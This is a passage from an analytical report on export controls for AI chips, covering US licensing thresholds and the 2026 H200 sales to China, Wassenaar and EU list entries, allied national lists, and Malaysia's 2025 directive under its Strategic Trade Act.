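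A 25 percent tariff that Trump imposed on January 14 helps to estimate the TPP of AMD's MI325X, the other chip that BIS names as an example. The tariff covers imported chips in two narrow bands, one with a TPP of 14,000 to 17,500 and a DRAM bandwidth of 4,500 to 5,000, and the other with a TPP of 20,800 to 21,100 and a bandwidth of 5,800 to 6,200. The law firm White & Case infers in *President Trump orders narrowly targeted 25% Section 232 tariff* that the bands are meant for the H200 and the MI325X. If so, since BIS puts the MI325X under 21,000, its TPP must be between 20,800 and 21,000, within 1 percent of the ceiling.

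| Chip | TPP | Total DRAM bandwidth (GB/s) | Below both BIS ceilings | In a tariff band |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | about 15,800 | 3,350 | yes | no |
| H200 | 15,832 | 4,800 | yes | yes |
| H200 NVL | 13,368 | 4,800 | yes | apparently not |
| MI325X | 20,800 to 21,000 | 5,800 to 6,200 | yes | yes |

Nvidia's supplier makes the H200 in Taiwan, but the export rule requires the chip to enter the United States for testing before it can go to China, and the tariff is due on entry. White & Case connect this to Trump's earlier demand for a 25 percent fee on the sales. In his proclamation, published in the Federal Register as *Adjusting Imports of Semiconductors, Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment, and Their Derivative Products* (2026), Trump justified the tariff by saying that chip imports threatened national security when they did not help build up the US supply chain. Chips for US data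 centers, research, startups and several other domestic uses are exempt from the tariff.

The evidence suggests that officials chose the products first and the numbers afterwards. The TPP ceiling is just above the MI325X, the December 8 announcement named the H200, and the tariff bands are so narrow that they nearly identify specific products. BIS did not estimate what a Chinese developer could do with a chip at a TPP of 20,000 that it could not do at 15,000, or explain why it chose 21,000 or 6,500. In BIS's *Department of Commerce Revises License Review Policy for Semiconductors Exported to China* (2026), Under Secretary Jeffrey Kessler said only that controls "should evolve with changes in technology" while protecting national security, and that controlled sales would strengthen the American technology ecosystem.

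BIS said the conditions should keep China's advanced computing from exceeding the capabilities or supply capacity of the United States. The 50 percent cap serves that aim more directly than the ceilings do, because it limits quantity. But it compares sales of one product at a time, and leaves out China's own chips and the newer processors that only US customers can buy.

### Approvals and deliveries

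Nvidia had sold no H200s to China by February 24, according to Bloomberg's *Nvidia Has Sold Zero H200s to China, Top US Export Enforcer Says* (2026). AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026) reported that Kessler told Congress in July that exports had been "minimal". By then the US licenses were no longer the main obstacle. The Chinese government was also deciding on imports case by case, and James's *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (2026) reported in August that most of the chips licensed to each buyer had to stay outside the mainland.

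Licensing data are normally confidential, but in November the House Foreign Affairs Committee, which oversees export controls, published some for December 2025 to May 2026. Its *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026) lists requests for 3.4 million AI chips and approvals for more than 879,000, about a quarter. Under the 50 percent cap, exporters could ship all the approved chips only if US customers had received about 1.76 million of the same models.

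Mathur's *Nvidia and AMD cleared for massive AI chip exports to China* lists approvals for 75,000 Nvidia chips each for Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent, and 75,000 AMD chips each for a Tencent subsidiary and the ride-hailing company Didi. The repeated figure suggests a limit per supplier and buyer, which the January rule does not contain. The records listed these orders as "not shipped".

Deliveries picked up later in the year, and Nvidia sold China $2.4 billion of licensed H200-generation chips in the quarter that ended on October 25. On November 17, Colette Kress, then Nvidia's interim chief executive, said the company had stopped shipping them but gave no reason. AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) reported that about 600,000 H200s were in storage in Hong Kong because Beijing had withheld approval for large-scale imports. Several major Chinese internet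 companies had received about 10,000 each. US approvals are therefore a poor guide to how many chips Chinese companies have.

### The dispute over the sales

Nvidia's Jensen Huang defended the sales in December, telling Congress that a complete ban would push China to build up its own chip industry. Dario Amodei, who heads the AI developer Anthropic, thinks the sales themselves would boost that industry, according to The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang has argued chip sales to China will help the US* (2026). Both have a commercial interest, since Nvidia sells the chips and Anthropic competes with the Chinese developers who would use them.

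The Business Times' opinion article *Nvidia's scandal gives US Congress the mandate to lock in export controls* favors tighter controls, but it says the strongest argument against them is Huang's, that without Nvidia, the Chinese company Huawei gets a protected home market in which to improve its chips. Events in 2026 weaken that argument. Washington made H200 exports possible, but Beijing limited imports to reduce its dependence on US technology, so Huawei had much of that protection without a US ban. These events do not prove Amodei right either, because too few chips arrived to test the effect of large sales.

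Other critics doubt that the conditions can keep the chips from the Chinese military. Alibaba, Tencent, Baidu and the carmaker BYD all received approvals. Arora points out in *Trump administration approved nearly 900,000 Nvidia and AMD AI chip shipments* that all four are on the Pentagon's list of alleged Chinese military-backed companies. Nvidia replied that the approvals came with "strict conditions and limited volumes". The January rule bars military end users as the export regulations define them, and BIS evidently did not treat being on the Pentagon's list as proof that a company is one. The critics have stronger evidence in the case of a Chinese university with deep ties to the armed forces, which reportedly bought H200s in October despite being on a US export blacklist. Either a check failed or the university got the chips by another route.

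There is also a dispute about who shaped the conditions. Nvidia's general counsel, Tim Teter, told the House committee that Nvidia had shown the proposed terms to Alibaba, ByteDance and perhaps others, and had passed their comments to US agencies. Khaleej Times' *Nvidia lawyer says Chinese tech giants gave feedback to US* (2026) reported that it was unclear whether the Commerce Department adopted any of the suggested changes. The department defended direct talks with license applicants as longstanding practice and said the resulting terms protected national security.

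Some members of Congress want to move part of the decision from BIS to Congress. According to Bloomberg's *Congress Revisits Export Curbs After Trump’s H200 Approval* (2025), the proposed AI Overwatch Act would require that Congress be notified of sales to adversaries of any processor at least as capable as the H20, and would let Congress block licenses. The H20 is below the 3A090 thresholds, so the bill would add a third cutoff, lower than the list's own.

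### A listing threshold and a licensing threshold

Before 2026, the US almost always refused to let datacenter chips that exceeded the thresholds in 3A090.a go to China, so a foreign official could predict the decision from the thresholds alone. Since January 2026, exceeding them has shown only that the exporter needs a license. The listing threshold for datacenter chips is a TPP of 4,800, or less for dense chips, and the licensing threshold is 21,000 with a memory limit. Whether chips between the two can go to China depends on the route and the buyer.

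| Sale of an H200 | US review policy under the January rule |
|---|---|
| From the United States to a civilian user in Shanghai, with every certification | case by case |
| From Taiwan directly to the same user | presumption of denial |
| From a distributor in Malaysia to the same user | presumption of denial |
| From that user to another company in Shanghai | presumption of denial |
| From the United States to a data center in Malaysia whose parent company is in Beijing | presumption of denial |

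The chip and its list code are the same in every row. A company in Beijing therefore has some chance of getting approval for H200s for a data center in China, while its subsidiary in Malaysia faces a presumption of denial for the same chips.

If another government has copied the 3A090 thresholds and wants its decisions to agree with Washington's, it could refuse every listed chip. This would match US policy on re-exports but be stricter than the United States is with its own exporters. Copying the two ceilings into its review policy would be worse, because it would then favor re-exports that BIS still reviews with a presumption of denial. It could copy some of the conditions, such as checking for military users and asking how a buyer screens its customers, but the rules on US supply, US orders and testing in the United States are specific to the US market.

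A government's simplest option is to ask the trader for the US license, as Malaysia does for re-exports. Its decisions then match US decisions even when US review policy changes, but it relies on BIS's judgment and has no guidance on chips outside US jurisdiction. It also has to watch more than the Commerce Control List. BIS made the January change with immediate effect and no comment period, and an official who tracked only amendments to 3A090 would have missed it.

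## The Wassenaar and European lists and allied national entries

Governments that do not want to rely only on BIS for their criteria have usually taken them from the Wassenaar Arrangement. Its members agree on common entries for electronics and computers but have not agreed on one for AI accelerators. Several US allies have written their own entries instead, and the European Union has had one since November 2025. The EU and Finnish entries use total processing performance (TPP), as the United States does, but with a higher threshold.

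### How the Wassenaar list changes

Member governments propose changes to the Wassenaar list. Technical experts from the member states discuss the proposals during the year, and the plenary meeting in Vienna, usually in December, adopts those that no member opposes. The Arrangement then publishes a new list. Each member brings the changes into its own law at its own pace, so an item can need a permit in one member state months before it does in another.

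Russia is a member of the Wassenaar Arrangement. According to the law firm Hogan Lovells' article *EU updates dual-use control list*, Russia has used its veto to block updates since it invaded Ukraine in 2022. The European Commission, the EU's executive body, wrote more cautiously in 2025 that the export control regimes had made few changes the year before because Russia's behavior made agreement difficult. Because the Arrangement keeps its discussions confidential, outsiders cannot check which proposals Russia blocked, or whether 3A090, which BIS had planned to submit, was among them.

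The regimes can still reach consensus on some changes. National Law Review's *EU export control list update* (2026) describes the changes that the EU adopted from the regimes in November 2026, many of which relax old controls. For example, rechargeable battery cells now need a permit only above 500 watt-hours per kilogram, up from 350, and the general power limit for one class of industrial laser doubled to 2 kilowatts. The Australia Group, which Russia has never joined, tightened a control that year on machines that build DNA. Members of a regime that includes Russia can apparently still agree to drop or loosen entries, but have trouble adding new ones for technology that matters in the war.

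### Adjusted peak performance

The Wassenaar list does have an entry for powerful computers, which carries the code 4A003 in the US and EU lists. Its measure is adjusted peak performance (APP), which replaced an older measure in 2006:

APP = (W₁ × R₁) + (W₂ × R₂) + … + (Wₙ × Rₙ)

R is a processor's peak speed in teraFLOPS, counting only additions and multiplications of floating-point numbers at least 64 bits long. W is a weight of 0.9 for vector processors and 0.3 for all others. Under the entry's definition, a vector processor has instructions that work on long rows of 64-bit numbers at once and registers that hold at least 64 of them. The sum covers all the processors in the computer and is expressed in weighted teraFLOPS (WT).

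The list covers computers above 70 WT. The limit was 0.75 WT in 2006, and members raised it in steps, through 8, 12.5, 16 and 29, as ordinary servers caught up with it, for a total increase of about 93 times. BIS has not changed the TPP threshold of 4,800 in 3A090 since setting it.

A typical AI server holds eight accelerators. Nvidia's H100 performs about 34 teraFLOPS at 64 bits in its general-purpose units, so eight of them reach 272 teraFLOPS. Graphics processors do not clearly meet the definition of a vector processor, so it is unclear which weight applies. The server's APP is 272 × 0.3 = 81.6 WT with the lower weight and about 245 WT with the higher one, so it is on the list either way.

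The H800, Nvidia's version of the chip for China, has the same TPP but a much lower APP, because Nvidia also cut its 64-bit speed to about 1 teraFLOPS. Eight H800s have an APP of 2.4 WT, or 7.2 WT with the higher weight, which is at most about a tenth of the limit.

| Server | 64-bit speed per chip | APP, weight 0.3 | APP, weight 0.9 | On the list at 70 WT | TPP per chip |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
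| Eight H100s | 34 teraFLOPS | 81.6 WT | 244.8 WT | yes | about 15,800 |
| Eight H800s | 1 teraFLOPS | 2.4 WT | 7.2 WT | no | about 15,800 |

The gap exists because the measure was designed for simulations, such as those of airflow or nuclear explosions. These run through very long chains of calculations in which rounding errors build up, so they need 64-bit numbers. Neural networks tolerate rounding well, and developers mostly train and run them at 16 bits or fewer. A chip designer can therefore remove nearly all the 64-bit hardware from an AI accelerator with little effect on its customers' work, and the list then no longer covers the server.

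APP also measures only one machine at a time, because the technical note to the entry does not add together processors that communicate over an ordinary network. A data center with a thousand linked servers therefore counts as a thousand computers, each of which can be below the limit even if they are all training a single model.

### The US package of September 2024

Some governments responded to the deadlock by agreeing on the wording of new entries and then adopting them separately, each under its own law. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) adopted the US entries in *Commerce Control List Additions and Revisions* (2024), which took effect on September 6, 2024. BIS said the new controls came out of extensive discussions with partners, and that it would also seek to add the items to the relevant multilateral list, as US law requires.

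Every item in the package needs a US license for every destination. BIS presumes approval for Country Group A:1, which consists mostly of Wassenaar members, and denial for the groups that include China and Russia. It decides other applications case by case.

A new license exception called Implemented Export Controls gives other governments an incentive to adopt matching controls. It removes the license requirement for exports and re-exports to a country that has adopted equivalent technical controls on the same item. Eligibility is item by item, so a country that lists quantum computers but not etching equipment gets license-free trade only in quantum computers. BIS keeps the table of eligible countries on its website and can add a country without amending the control list.

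Finland joined that table quickly. Its new export control act, with a national control list, came into force on September 15, 2024, and the United States made the country eligible two days later, according to *United States liberalises export of high technology products to Finland* (2024), from Finland's Ministry for Foreign Affairs. The ministry said one purpose of the list was access to foreign high technology.

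The EU later adopted entries on the same subjects. Readers can match them to the US codes using the European Commission's *Summary of 2025 amendments to Annex I to Regulation (EU) 2021/821* (2025).

| Subject | US code, September 2024 | EU code, November 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Quantum computers | 4A906 | 4A506 |
| Chips and signal amplifiers for very low temperatures | 3A901 | 3A501.a.15 and b.13 |
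| Cryogenic cooling systems | 3A904 | 3A504 |
| Equipment for testing wafers at very low temperatures | 3B904 | 3B504 |
| Scanning electron microscopes for chipmaking | 3B903 | 3B503 |
| Dry etching equipment | 3B001.c.1.a and c.1.c | 3B501.k |
| Masks for extreme ultraviolet lithography | 3B001.q | 3B501.l |
| Silicon and germanium materials, mainly for quantum chips | 3C907 to 3C909 | 3C507 to 3C509 |
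| Technology for making gate-all-around transistors | 3E905 | 3E505 |
| Metal 3D printing equipment | 2B910 | 2B510 |
| Coating technology for high temperatures | 2E903 | 2E503.g |
| AI accelerators | not in the package | 3A501.a.16 |

In most rows the EU code is the US code with a 5 in place of the 9, which suggests that both sides worked from a common plan. The last row does not fit this pattern. BIS put no AI accelerators in the package, and 3A090 is not among the entries eligible for the license exception. A country that adopts its own chip entry therefore gets no easier access to US chips through this route, and needs some other reason to adopt it.

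Traders also can't assume that the same code covers the same items in every country. In the US list, 3A901 covers components for quantum computing, but in Finland's list it also has a paragraph for AI chips.

### From a commitment to an EU entry

The EU's common strategic item list is Annex I to its dual-use regulation. It applies directly in all 27 member states, but national authorities decide on each license. The European Commission may amend the annex only in line with commitments that the member states or the EU have accepted as members of export control regimes or by treaty. The EU is not a member of the Wassenaar Arrangement. According to the Commission, the EU belongs to only one of the four regimes behind most of its controls, the Australia Group.

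For decades the Commission mostly copied what the regimes had agreed. With Wassenaar deadlocked, continuing to do so would have left the new technologies off the EU list, and France, Germany, Italy, Spain, Sweden, the Netherlands and Finland adopted their own lists. Hogan Lovells describes these as differing in language, legal form and coverage.

In a white paper of January 2024, the Commission proposed that if all the member states accepted a commitment to control an item, it could treat that as the commitment the regulation requires, even without a decision by the Wassenaar Arrangement as a whole. The member states accepted new commitments on May 23, 2025, and told the Commission they had done so "also as members of the Wassenaar Arrangement". The European Studies Unit at the University of Liège writes in *Publication of the updated Annex I to Regulation 2021/821 for 2025* (2025) that the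 update covers risks on which the regimes could not agree unanimously but which the EU states endorsed.

This reading relies on Article 17 of the regulation, which refers to commitments that states have accepted as members of a regime and does not require a decision by the regime itself. The Commission's view of its powers is plausible, but an exporter challenging an entry could argue that a promise among the 27 EU states is not a commitment under the 42-member Wassenaar Arrangement.

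The rest of the procedure is routine. The Commission sent the documents to the European Parliament and the Council of the EU on June 5, 2025, consulted the member states' dual-use experts on June 12, and adopted the act on September 8. Parliament and the Council then had two months to object, and either could have extended that period by two more. Neither objected, and the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/2003* (2025) appeared in the Official Journal on November 14 and took effect the next day, just under six months after the states' commitment. In 2026 the process took about seven months, from April 15 to November 20.

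The Commission replaces the entire annex each year, which makes the EU list convenient for other countries to copy. Norway, which is outside the EU, uses it as List II of its own export control regulation. Norway amends its list once an EU update is in force, according to Mondaq's *EU Updates Annex I To The Dual-use Regulation* (2026).

### The EU entry for AI chips

The new entry, 3A501.a.16, covers integrated circuits with a TPP of 6,000 or more. A companion entry, 4A507, covers computers, electronic assemblies and components that contain such a chip. The definition of TPP follows the US one almost word for word. The 2025 entry did not use performance density or distinguish datacenter chips from consumer ones.

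The Commission's technical note on the threshold contains an error that seems to come from the American text. It gives the example of a chip that performs 750 trillion integer operations per second at 8 bits, or 300 teraFLOPS at 16 bits. The integer figure gives a TPP of 750 × 8 = 6,000, but the 16-bit figure gives 300 × 16 = 4,800, which is the US threshold. BIS's example also uses 300 teraFLOPS, so the drafters seem to have updated only the integer figure. The correct 16-bit figure would have been 375 teraFLOPS.

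The slip affects Nvidia's A100, which reaches 312 teraFLOPS at 16 bits. An exporter who relied on the example would conclude that the 2025 entry covered the chip, but by the formula its TPP is 4,992, below the 6,000 threshold. The formula and threshold should prevail over an illustration, but a government that copies the text also reproduces the misleading example.

A year later the EU removed most of the difference between its entry and the stricter part of 3A090. Since November 20, 2026, it has also listed chips with a TPP of at least 1,600 but below 6,000 if their performance density is 5.92 or more and they are designed for data centers. The figures 1,600 and 5.92 match paragraph a.2 of the October 2023 US text, so the EU adopted the US density test almost exactly three years after it took effect.

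The table applies both versions to chips from earlier sections and to one gaming product, Nvidia's RTX 4090. Every other chip is assumed to be designed and marketed for data centers.

| Chip | TPP | Density | US 3A090, 2023 text | EU list from November 2025 | EU list from November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 and H800 | about 15,800 | 19.4 | covered | covered | covered |
| A100 and A800 | 4,992 | 6.0 | covered | outside | covered |
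| RTX 4090 (gaming) | about 5,300 | 8.7 | covered | outside | outside |
| Hypothetical, small | 3,200 | 6.4 | covered | outside | covered |
| Hypothetical, medium | 3,200 | 3.2 | covered | outside | outside |
| H20 | 2,368 | 2.9 | outside | outside | outside |

Two differences remain. The EU has no equivalent of 3A090.b, the US paragraph for weaker chips of moderate density, so the medium version of the hypothetical chip needs a US license for China but is not on the EU list. A chip with a TPP between 4,800 and 6,000 also stays off the EU list if its density is under 5.92 or it is not meant for data centers. This second gap is narrow for datacenter chips, because a single-die chip with a TPP above roughly 5,080 exceeds the density limit even at the largest size lithography machines can print. Using the rest of the gap would require more than one large die.

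Adding an item to Annex I not only creates a license requirement but also automatically extends the EU's sanctions on Russia, which prohibit sales of everything in the annex, subject to some exceptions. A standing authorization called EU001 lets exporters make eligible shipments without an individual license to a few close partners, including the United States, Japan and the United Kingdom, but it does not cover Malaysia, Singapore, South Korea or Taiwan.

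### Which allied lists cover AI chips

The United Kingdom and Finland moved before the EU. The UK created a national entry for chips, PL9013, in 2024 through its *Amendments to the Export Control Order 2008*. In a notice to exporters, *NTE 2025/06* (2025), the UK licensing authority, the Export Control Joint Unit, announced new parameters for paragraph a.4 of that entry, which it said was aimed at the chips "most suitable for AI training". The parameters changed on May 20, 2025, under regulations that the unit described in *NTE 2025/13* (2025).

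The UK deleted the entry later the same year and moved the controls into a "500 series" modeled on the EU's. The unit explained in *NTE 2025/30* (2025) that EU controls apply directly in Northern Ireland, and that having two sets of rules made compliance harder for businesses across the country. The EU's 2026 additions took effect in Northern Ireland immediately, but Great Britain has to amend its own list to match them.

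Finland's entry took effect in September 2024, fourteen months before the EU's, and already used the threshold of 6,000. Aalto University's *National Control List* (2024), an unofficial English translation for the university's staff, lists graphics processors, tensor processors, vision processors and programmable chips among its examples. The Finnish text also adds together digital processors and "primitive computational units", a term from the US entry of October 2022. Finland combined a measure from the second US version with part of the structure of the first.

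| List | Entry for AI chips | Test | In force |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wassenaar Arrangement | none | computers only, APP above 70 WT | n/a |
| United Kingdom, national entry | PL9013.a.4 | chips suited to AI training, parameters revised in May 2025 | 2024 to late 2025 |
| United Kingdom, current list | 500 series | aligned with the EU's 2025 entry | late 2025 |
| Finland | 3A901.c | TPP of 6,000 or more | September 15, 2024 |
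| European Union | 3A501.a.16 | TPP of 6,000 or more | November 15, 2025 |
| European Union, addition | new band for datacenter chips | TPP of 1,600 to under 6,000 and density of 5.92 or more | November 20, 2026 |
| Netherlands | none in the national list | EU entries apply directly | as for the EU |

National lists reflect different priorities. The Netherlands, home to ASML, the main maker of advanced lithography machines, concentrates its list on chipmaking equipment and the related software and technology. The barrister Maya Lester (2026), in *EU publishes compilation of national dual-use control lists*, compares it with Spain's list, which ranges from quantum computers to surveillance systems, and Finland's, which still covered GPUs and TPUs in July 2026. Before November 2025, Dutch rules did not require a company reselling accelerators to get a permit based on the chips' performance,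 but US re-export rules still applied, as did the EU's catch-all control for certain weapons and military uses.

Under Article 10 of the EU dual-use regulation, a member state can require a permit for an item that appears only on another member state's published list, so the Netherlands could in principle have required permits based on Finland's chip entry. Some states and regions also control unlisted goods more strictly. In Belgium, Flanders and Wallonia require a permit when the exporter merely has grounds to suspect a weapons-related use, according to the European Commission's (2026) notice on national measures.

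Appearing in the US table of eligible countries does not show that Japan, South Korea or Taiwan lists AI chips, because the exception does not cover those chips. Finding out requires checking each country's current list. Japan and South Korea, as Wassenaar members, have committed to the computer entry and its APP limit. Taiwan is not a member but bases its dual-use list on the EU's, so it can add the new European entry by adopting the updated text. In all three places, US re-export and foreign direct product rules apply to most leading accelerators regardless of local law, and the US foundry presumption binds the Taiwanese companies that manufacture them.

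### Agreed or national listing

BIS supports agreed lists in principle. In its September 2024 rule, it cited the US law that calls multilateral controls the most effective, and argued that controls work best when supplier countries act together. Agreed entries also spread the burden. If one country requires a permit and its neighbor does not, companies in the first country lose time and sales, and buyers can order from the neighbor instead. The Commission made the same argument within the EU, and wanted uniform public controls to start on the same date in all 27 member states.

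Agreed entries are also easier to defend abroad. A government that refuses a sale under a Wassenaar entry can say that 42 states, including some that are not US allies, consider the item sensitive. If it refuses under a copy of 3A090, the buyer's government may reasonably see the decision as an American one. That objection is probably weaker for the EU's 500 series, which rests on a European commitment, although its thresholds came largely from the United States.

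The argument for national listing is that it is faster. The United States listed AI chips in October 2022. The UK followed in 2024, Finland about 23 months after the United States, and the EU after 37 months, while the Wassenaar list still has no such entry. BIS revised the US entry three times in those 37 months. The Wassenaar list is updated annually and needs every member's consent, so it could not have kept up even without Russia's veto. That veto lets Russia, one of the countries the controls target, block any Wassenaar entry for AI chips.

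Because the UK went first, British exporters had to deal with a new entry, new parameters and a new code within about two years. Unequal burdens across countries matter less for AI chips than for most goods, because US re-export rules already apply to the same Nvidia product in London, Helsinki or Tokyo. They would matter more if a European company designed a competitive accelerator with too little US technology to fall under those rules.

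The arrangement that has emerged since 2024 combines parts of both approaches. Like-minded states agree on the text together and legislate separately, which avoids the veto and keeps the entries similar. But the group has no charter or published procedure, and for the items in the US package, BIS judges whether another country's parameters are close enough to qualify. States outside the group, including Malaysia and Singapore, can copy the entries but have no say in them. Those two countries would have no say in a Wassenaar entry either, since neither is a member.

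## Malaysia's 2025 directive on AI chips

Malaysia adopted the US test for AI chips without adding the chips to its strategic item list. On July 14, 2025, the Ministry of Investment, Trade and Industry (MITI) issued a directive under the catch-all control in the Strategic Trade Act 2010, with an annex that nearly copies 3A090, including its thresholds. US law requires a license to send a listed chip to China whatever the buyer plans to do with it, but the Malaysian directive imposes a duty, at least on paper, only when the exporter knows or suspects a link to weapons of mass destruction.

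### Pressure from Washington

In early 2025 US officials suspected that restricted Nvidia chips were reaching China through Southeast Asia. In February Singapore charged three men with fraud for allegedly misleading suppliers about where servers would end up. A Singaporean minister said that the servers had gone on to Malaysia and might contain Nvidia chips, and that Singapore did not know whether Malaysia was the final stop. In March Malaysia's trade minister at the time, Tengku Zafrul Aziz, said the United States had asked Malaysia to monitor every shipment of Nvidia chips. In early July, press reports said the US Commerce Department had drafted a rule to restrict sales of AI chips to Malaysia and Thailand.

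Malaysia was also negotiating over tariffs. A week before the directive, President Trump wrote to Malaysia's king and threatened a 25 percent tariff from August 1. The day after the announcement, Lu (2025) reported in *Malaysia to Tighten Domestic Oversight of US Chip Movements* that MITI had acted partly in the hope of a lower rate. The rate that took effect in August was 19 percent, but the talks covered many other issues, so it is hard to say what the chip rule contributed.

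In its press statement *Export, Transshipment and Transit of High-Performance AI Chips of US Origin* (2025), MITI said the measure closed a regulatory gap while the government considered whether to formally list the chips. It also told companies to respect the international obligations that apply to them so that they avoid secondary sanctions.

The ministry had used the same method for ball bearings seven months earlier. Its page *Strategic Trade Act (STA) 2010* includes a December 2024 directive with the same 30 days' notice and the same two triggers, which identified the bearings by customs tariff code, with no performance test. A third directive, on isocyanates (a group of chemicals) and the equipment to make them, lasted from August 2025 to May 2026, when MITI withdrew it in a brief notice. MITI can therefore issue, revise or cancel such a measure in a day, which suits a product whose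 US thresholds may change at short notice.

### Section 12 of the Strategic Trade Act

Under the act's ordinary rules, the minister adds an item to the strategic item list by an order in the Gazette, the government's official journal. Anyone who exports, transships or brings that item through Malaysia in transit then needs a permit. Section 12, as drafted in the *Strategic Trade Bill 2010* (Parliament of Malaysia, 2010), requires exporters to notify the authorities at least 30 days before shipping an unlisted item if they know, have reason to believe or have been told by the authorities that it "will or may be used for a restricted activity". Officials then decide whether the shipment may go ahead, and may require a permit for it.

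A restricted activity is any activity that supports the development, production, handling, use, maintenance, storage or spread of weapons of mass destruction (nuclear, chemical or biological) and their delivery systems. Taking part in transactions with people engaged in such activities also counts as a restricted activity.

The first part does not cover conventional military use, such as running an army's logistics software, although such uses are among the main US reasons for controlling accelerators. The second part may reach somewhat further, though the act does not settle this. If one department of a university works on nuclear warheads, a sale to its computer science department could count as a transaction with a party engaged in a restricted activity, even if the chips are never used for weapons work.

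Parliament changed section 12 in 2017. The original duty covered exports only, which would have left out much of what happens in Malaysian ports. Parliament of Malaysia's *Strategic Trade (Amendment) Act 2017* (2017) extended it to transshipment and transit. It also turned minimum penalties into maximum ones, which the government justified as making the law friendlier to trade. For goods other than arms, the current limits are:

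| Offender | Knew the shipment was unlawful | Did not know |
|---|---|---|
| Individual | 10 years in prison, a fine of 10 million ringgit, or both | 5 years in prison, a fine of 5 million ringgit, or both |
| Company | fine of 20 million ringgit | fine of 10 million ringgit |

The same amendment allows settlement without a trial for offenses that the minister specifies in regulations. With the public prosecutor's written consent, an officer can offer to drop the matter for a payment of up to half the maximum fine.

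The Strategic Trade Controller, who runs the system, signed MITI's *Directive of the Strategic Trade Controller No. 1/2025* (2025) under powers to deal with unlisted items, issue directives on export screening and do anything incidental to those tasks. The power to add items to the list belongs to the minister. The directive can explain how exporters should meet the duty in section 12, but it probably cannot widen that duty.

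### Annex I beside the US entry

Annex I of the directive lists the chips and computers it covers. The law firm Baker McKenzie says the scope of 3U090 mirrors that of 3A090, and a comparison of the two texts confirms this.

| Subject | US code and test | Malaysian code | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most powerful chips | 3A090.a: TPP of 4,800 or more, or 1,600 or more with a density of 5.92 or more | 3U090.a | none |
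| Weaker chips | 3A090.b: TPP of 2,400 to under 4,800 with a density of 1.6 to under 5.92, or TPP of 1,600 or more with a density of 3.2 to under 5.92 | 3U090.b | none |
| Stand-alone high-bandwidth memory | 3A090.c: bandwidth density above 2 | none | left out |
| Computers, assemblies and components with such chips | 4A090 | 4U090 | none |
| Overlap with listed electronics | 3A001.z | 3A001.u | letter only |
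| Overlap with listed computers | 4A003.z, 4A004.z, 4A005.z | 4A003.u, 4A004.u, 4A005.u | letter only |
| Overlap with encryption hardware | 5A002.z, 5A004.z | 5A002.u, 5A004.u | letter only |
| Mass-market encryption hardware | 5A992.z | 5U992 | code only |
| Overlap with encryption software | 5D002.z, 5D992.z | none | left out |

The notes also match the American ones, including the types of chip covered, the exclusion for chips not meant for datacenters, the rules for calculating TPP and performance density, and the worked example. The US note refers to the speed a manufacturer claims "in a manual or brochure", which MITI miscopied as "in annual or brochure".

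The code letters follow from the European origin of Malaysia's list. The list already had entries such as 3A001 and 5A002, so MITI added a ".u" paragraph to each, much as BIS added ".z" paragraphs to its own entries. Malaysia's list lacked the American codes 3A090, 4A090 and 5A992, so for those MITI replaced the A with a U.

### Unlisted codes for listed goods

The ".u" codes close the same classification loophole as the ".z" codes. But BIS used the ".z" paragraphs to add a stricter license requirement to goods that were already on its list. In Malaysia, goods that meet the description in 3A001 or 5A002 are already strategic items, and exporting them requires a permit under the ordinary rules. The act defines unlisted items as those the minister has not prescribed as strategic. Six of the codes in Annex I therefore describe goods as unlisted even though they are already on the list.

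Baker McKenzie advises exporters to check the strategic item list first, because a chip on it needs a permit whether or not it is also in Annex I. The overlap gives odd results for servers. Malaysia's list follows the European one, which covers computers by adjusted peak performance, a measure of 64-bit speed. The table assumes that the two lists use the same limit and that none of the goods has an encryption function that would put it on the list separately.

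| Goods | On the strategic item list | In Annex I | Malaysian duty on a literal reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Server with eight H100s | yes, 4A003 | 4A003.u, 4U090.a | permit for every export |
| Server with eight H800s | no | 4U090.a | notice if the exporter knows or suspects weapons use |
| Single H100 chip | no | 3U090.a | same |
| RTX 4090 gaming card | no | 4U090.a | same |
| H20 chip | no | no | only the general duty in section 12 |
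| High-bandwidth memory, stand-alone | no | no | only the general duty in section 12 |

The first two servers are about equally useful for AI, but one needs a permit for any buyer. The other has no export requirements if the exporter has no suspicions, because the H800 has a lower 64-bit speed.

The last two rows also show that Annex I adds little to the law. Before July 2025, Section 12 already applied to every unlisted item, including chips, if the exporter suspected weapons use. Exporters and customs officers can now see from the annex which chips MITI is watching.

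### What MITI left out

MITI copied the October 2023 version of the US entry, although BIS had extended the entry twice by the time of the directive. MITI's version therefore lacks the December 2024 paragraph on high-bandwidth memory and the January 2025 foundry presumption, under which BIS treats certain advanced chips as covered until an approved source confirms that they are not.

The second omission could affect Malaysia more than most countries, because it has a large industry that packages and tests chips for foreign customers. The January 2025 rule (Federal Register, 2025) was partly meant to help such companies comply with US law. Under Annex I, by contrast, a Malaysian packaging plant may rely on the claimed performance. MITI's guidance partly makes up for this by asking companies to submit a form when they cannot tell whether a product meets the specification.

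Annex I has no counterpart to the US notification procedure for gaming chips and weaker datacenter chips. The directive also has no list of destinations, test of where the buyer's parent company is based, or license review policy. MITI has not published how it would judge an application to send an H100 to Shanghai compared with one to Tokyo.

The act limits the directive's reach in two further ways. First, its registration rules for brokers, who arrange sales between foreign countries, apply only to strategic items. They therefore don't cover a Kuala Lumpur firm that arranges a sale of single H100s from Taiwan to China if the chips never enter Malaysia. Second, the directive applies only when chips move, so it doesn't cover a Chinese company that rents computing time on servers in Johor.

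### Two versions of the annex

MITI published the annex again in its *Industry Guideline in Compliance to Directive of Strategic Trade Controller No.1/2025*, a handbook for traders. The thresholds, notes and codes are the same except in one row. The directive divides 4U090 into paragraph a, for computers with chips that meet 3U090.a, and paragraph b, for those with chips that meet 3U090.b. The guideline covers both in one paragraph.

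Both versions cover the same computers, so the difference does not change what an exporter must notify. It might cause confusion over paperwork, since a manufacturer's classification letter would use the two-part US code, while the guideline's form has one box for 4U090. It could matter more if MITI began to treat the two groups differently, as BIS does.

MITI announced a revised directive and an updated guideline on December 8, 2025. The revised directive is still dated July 14, 2025, so companies cannot tell the two versions apart by date. The announcement explains only one change, on permits for several shipments, which appears in the guideline but not in the directive.

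### From classification to permit

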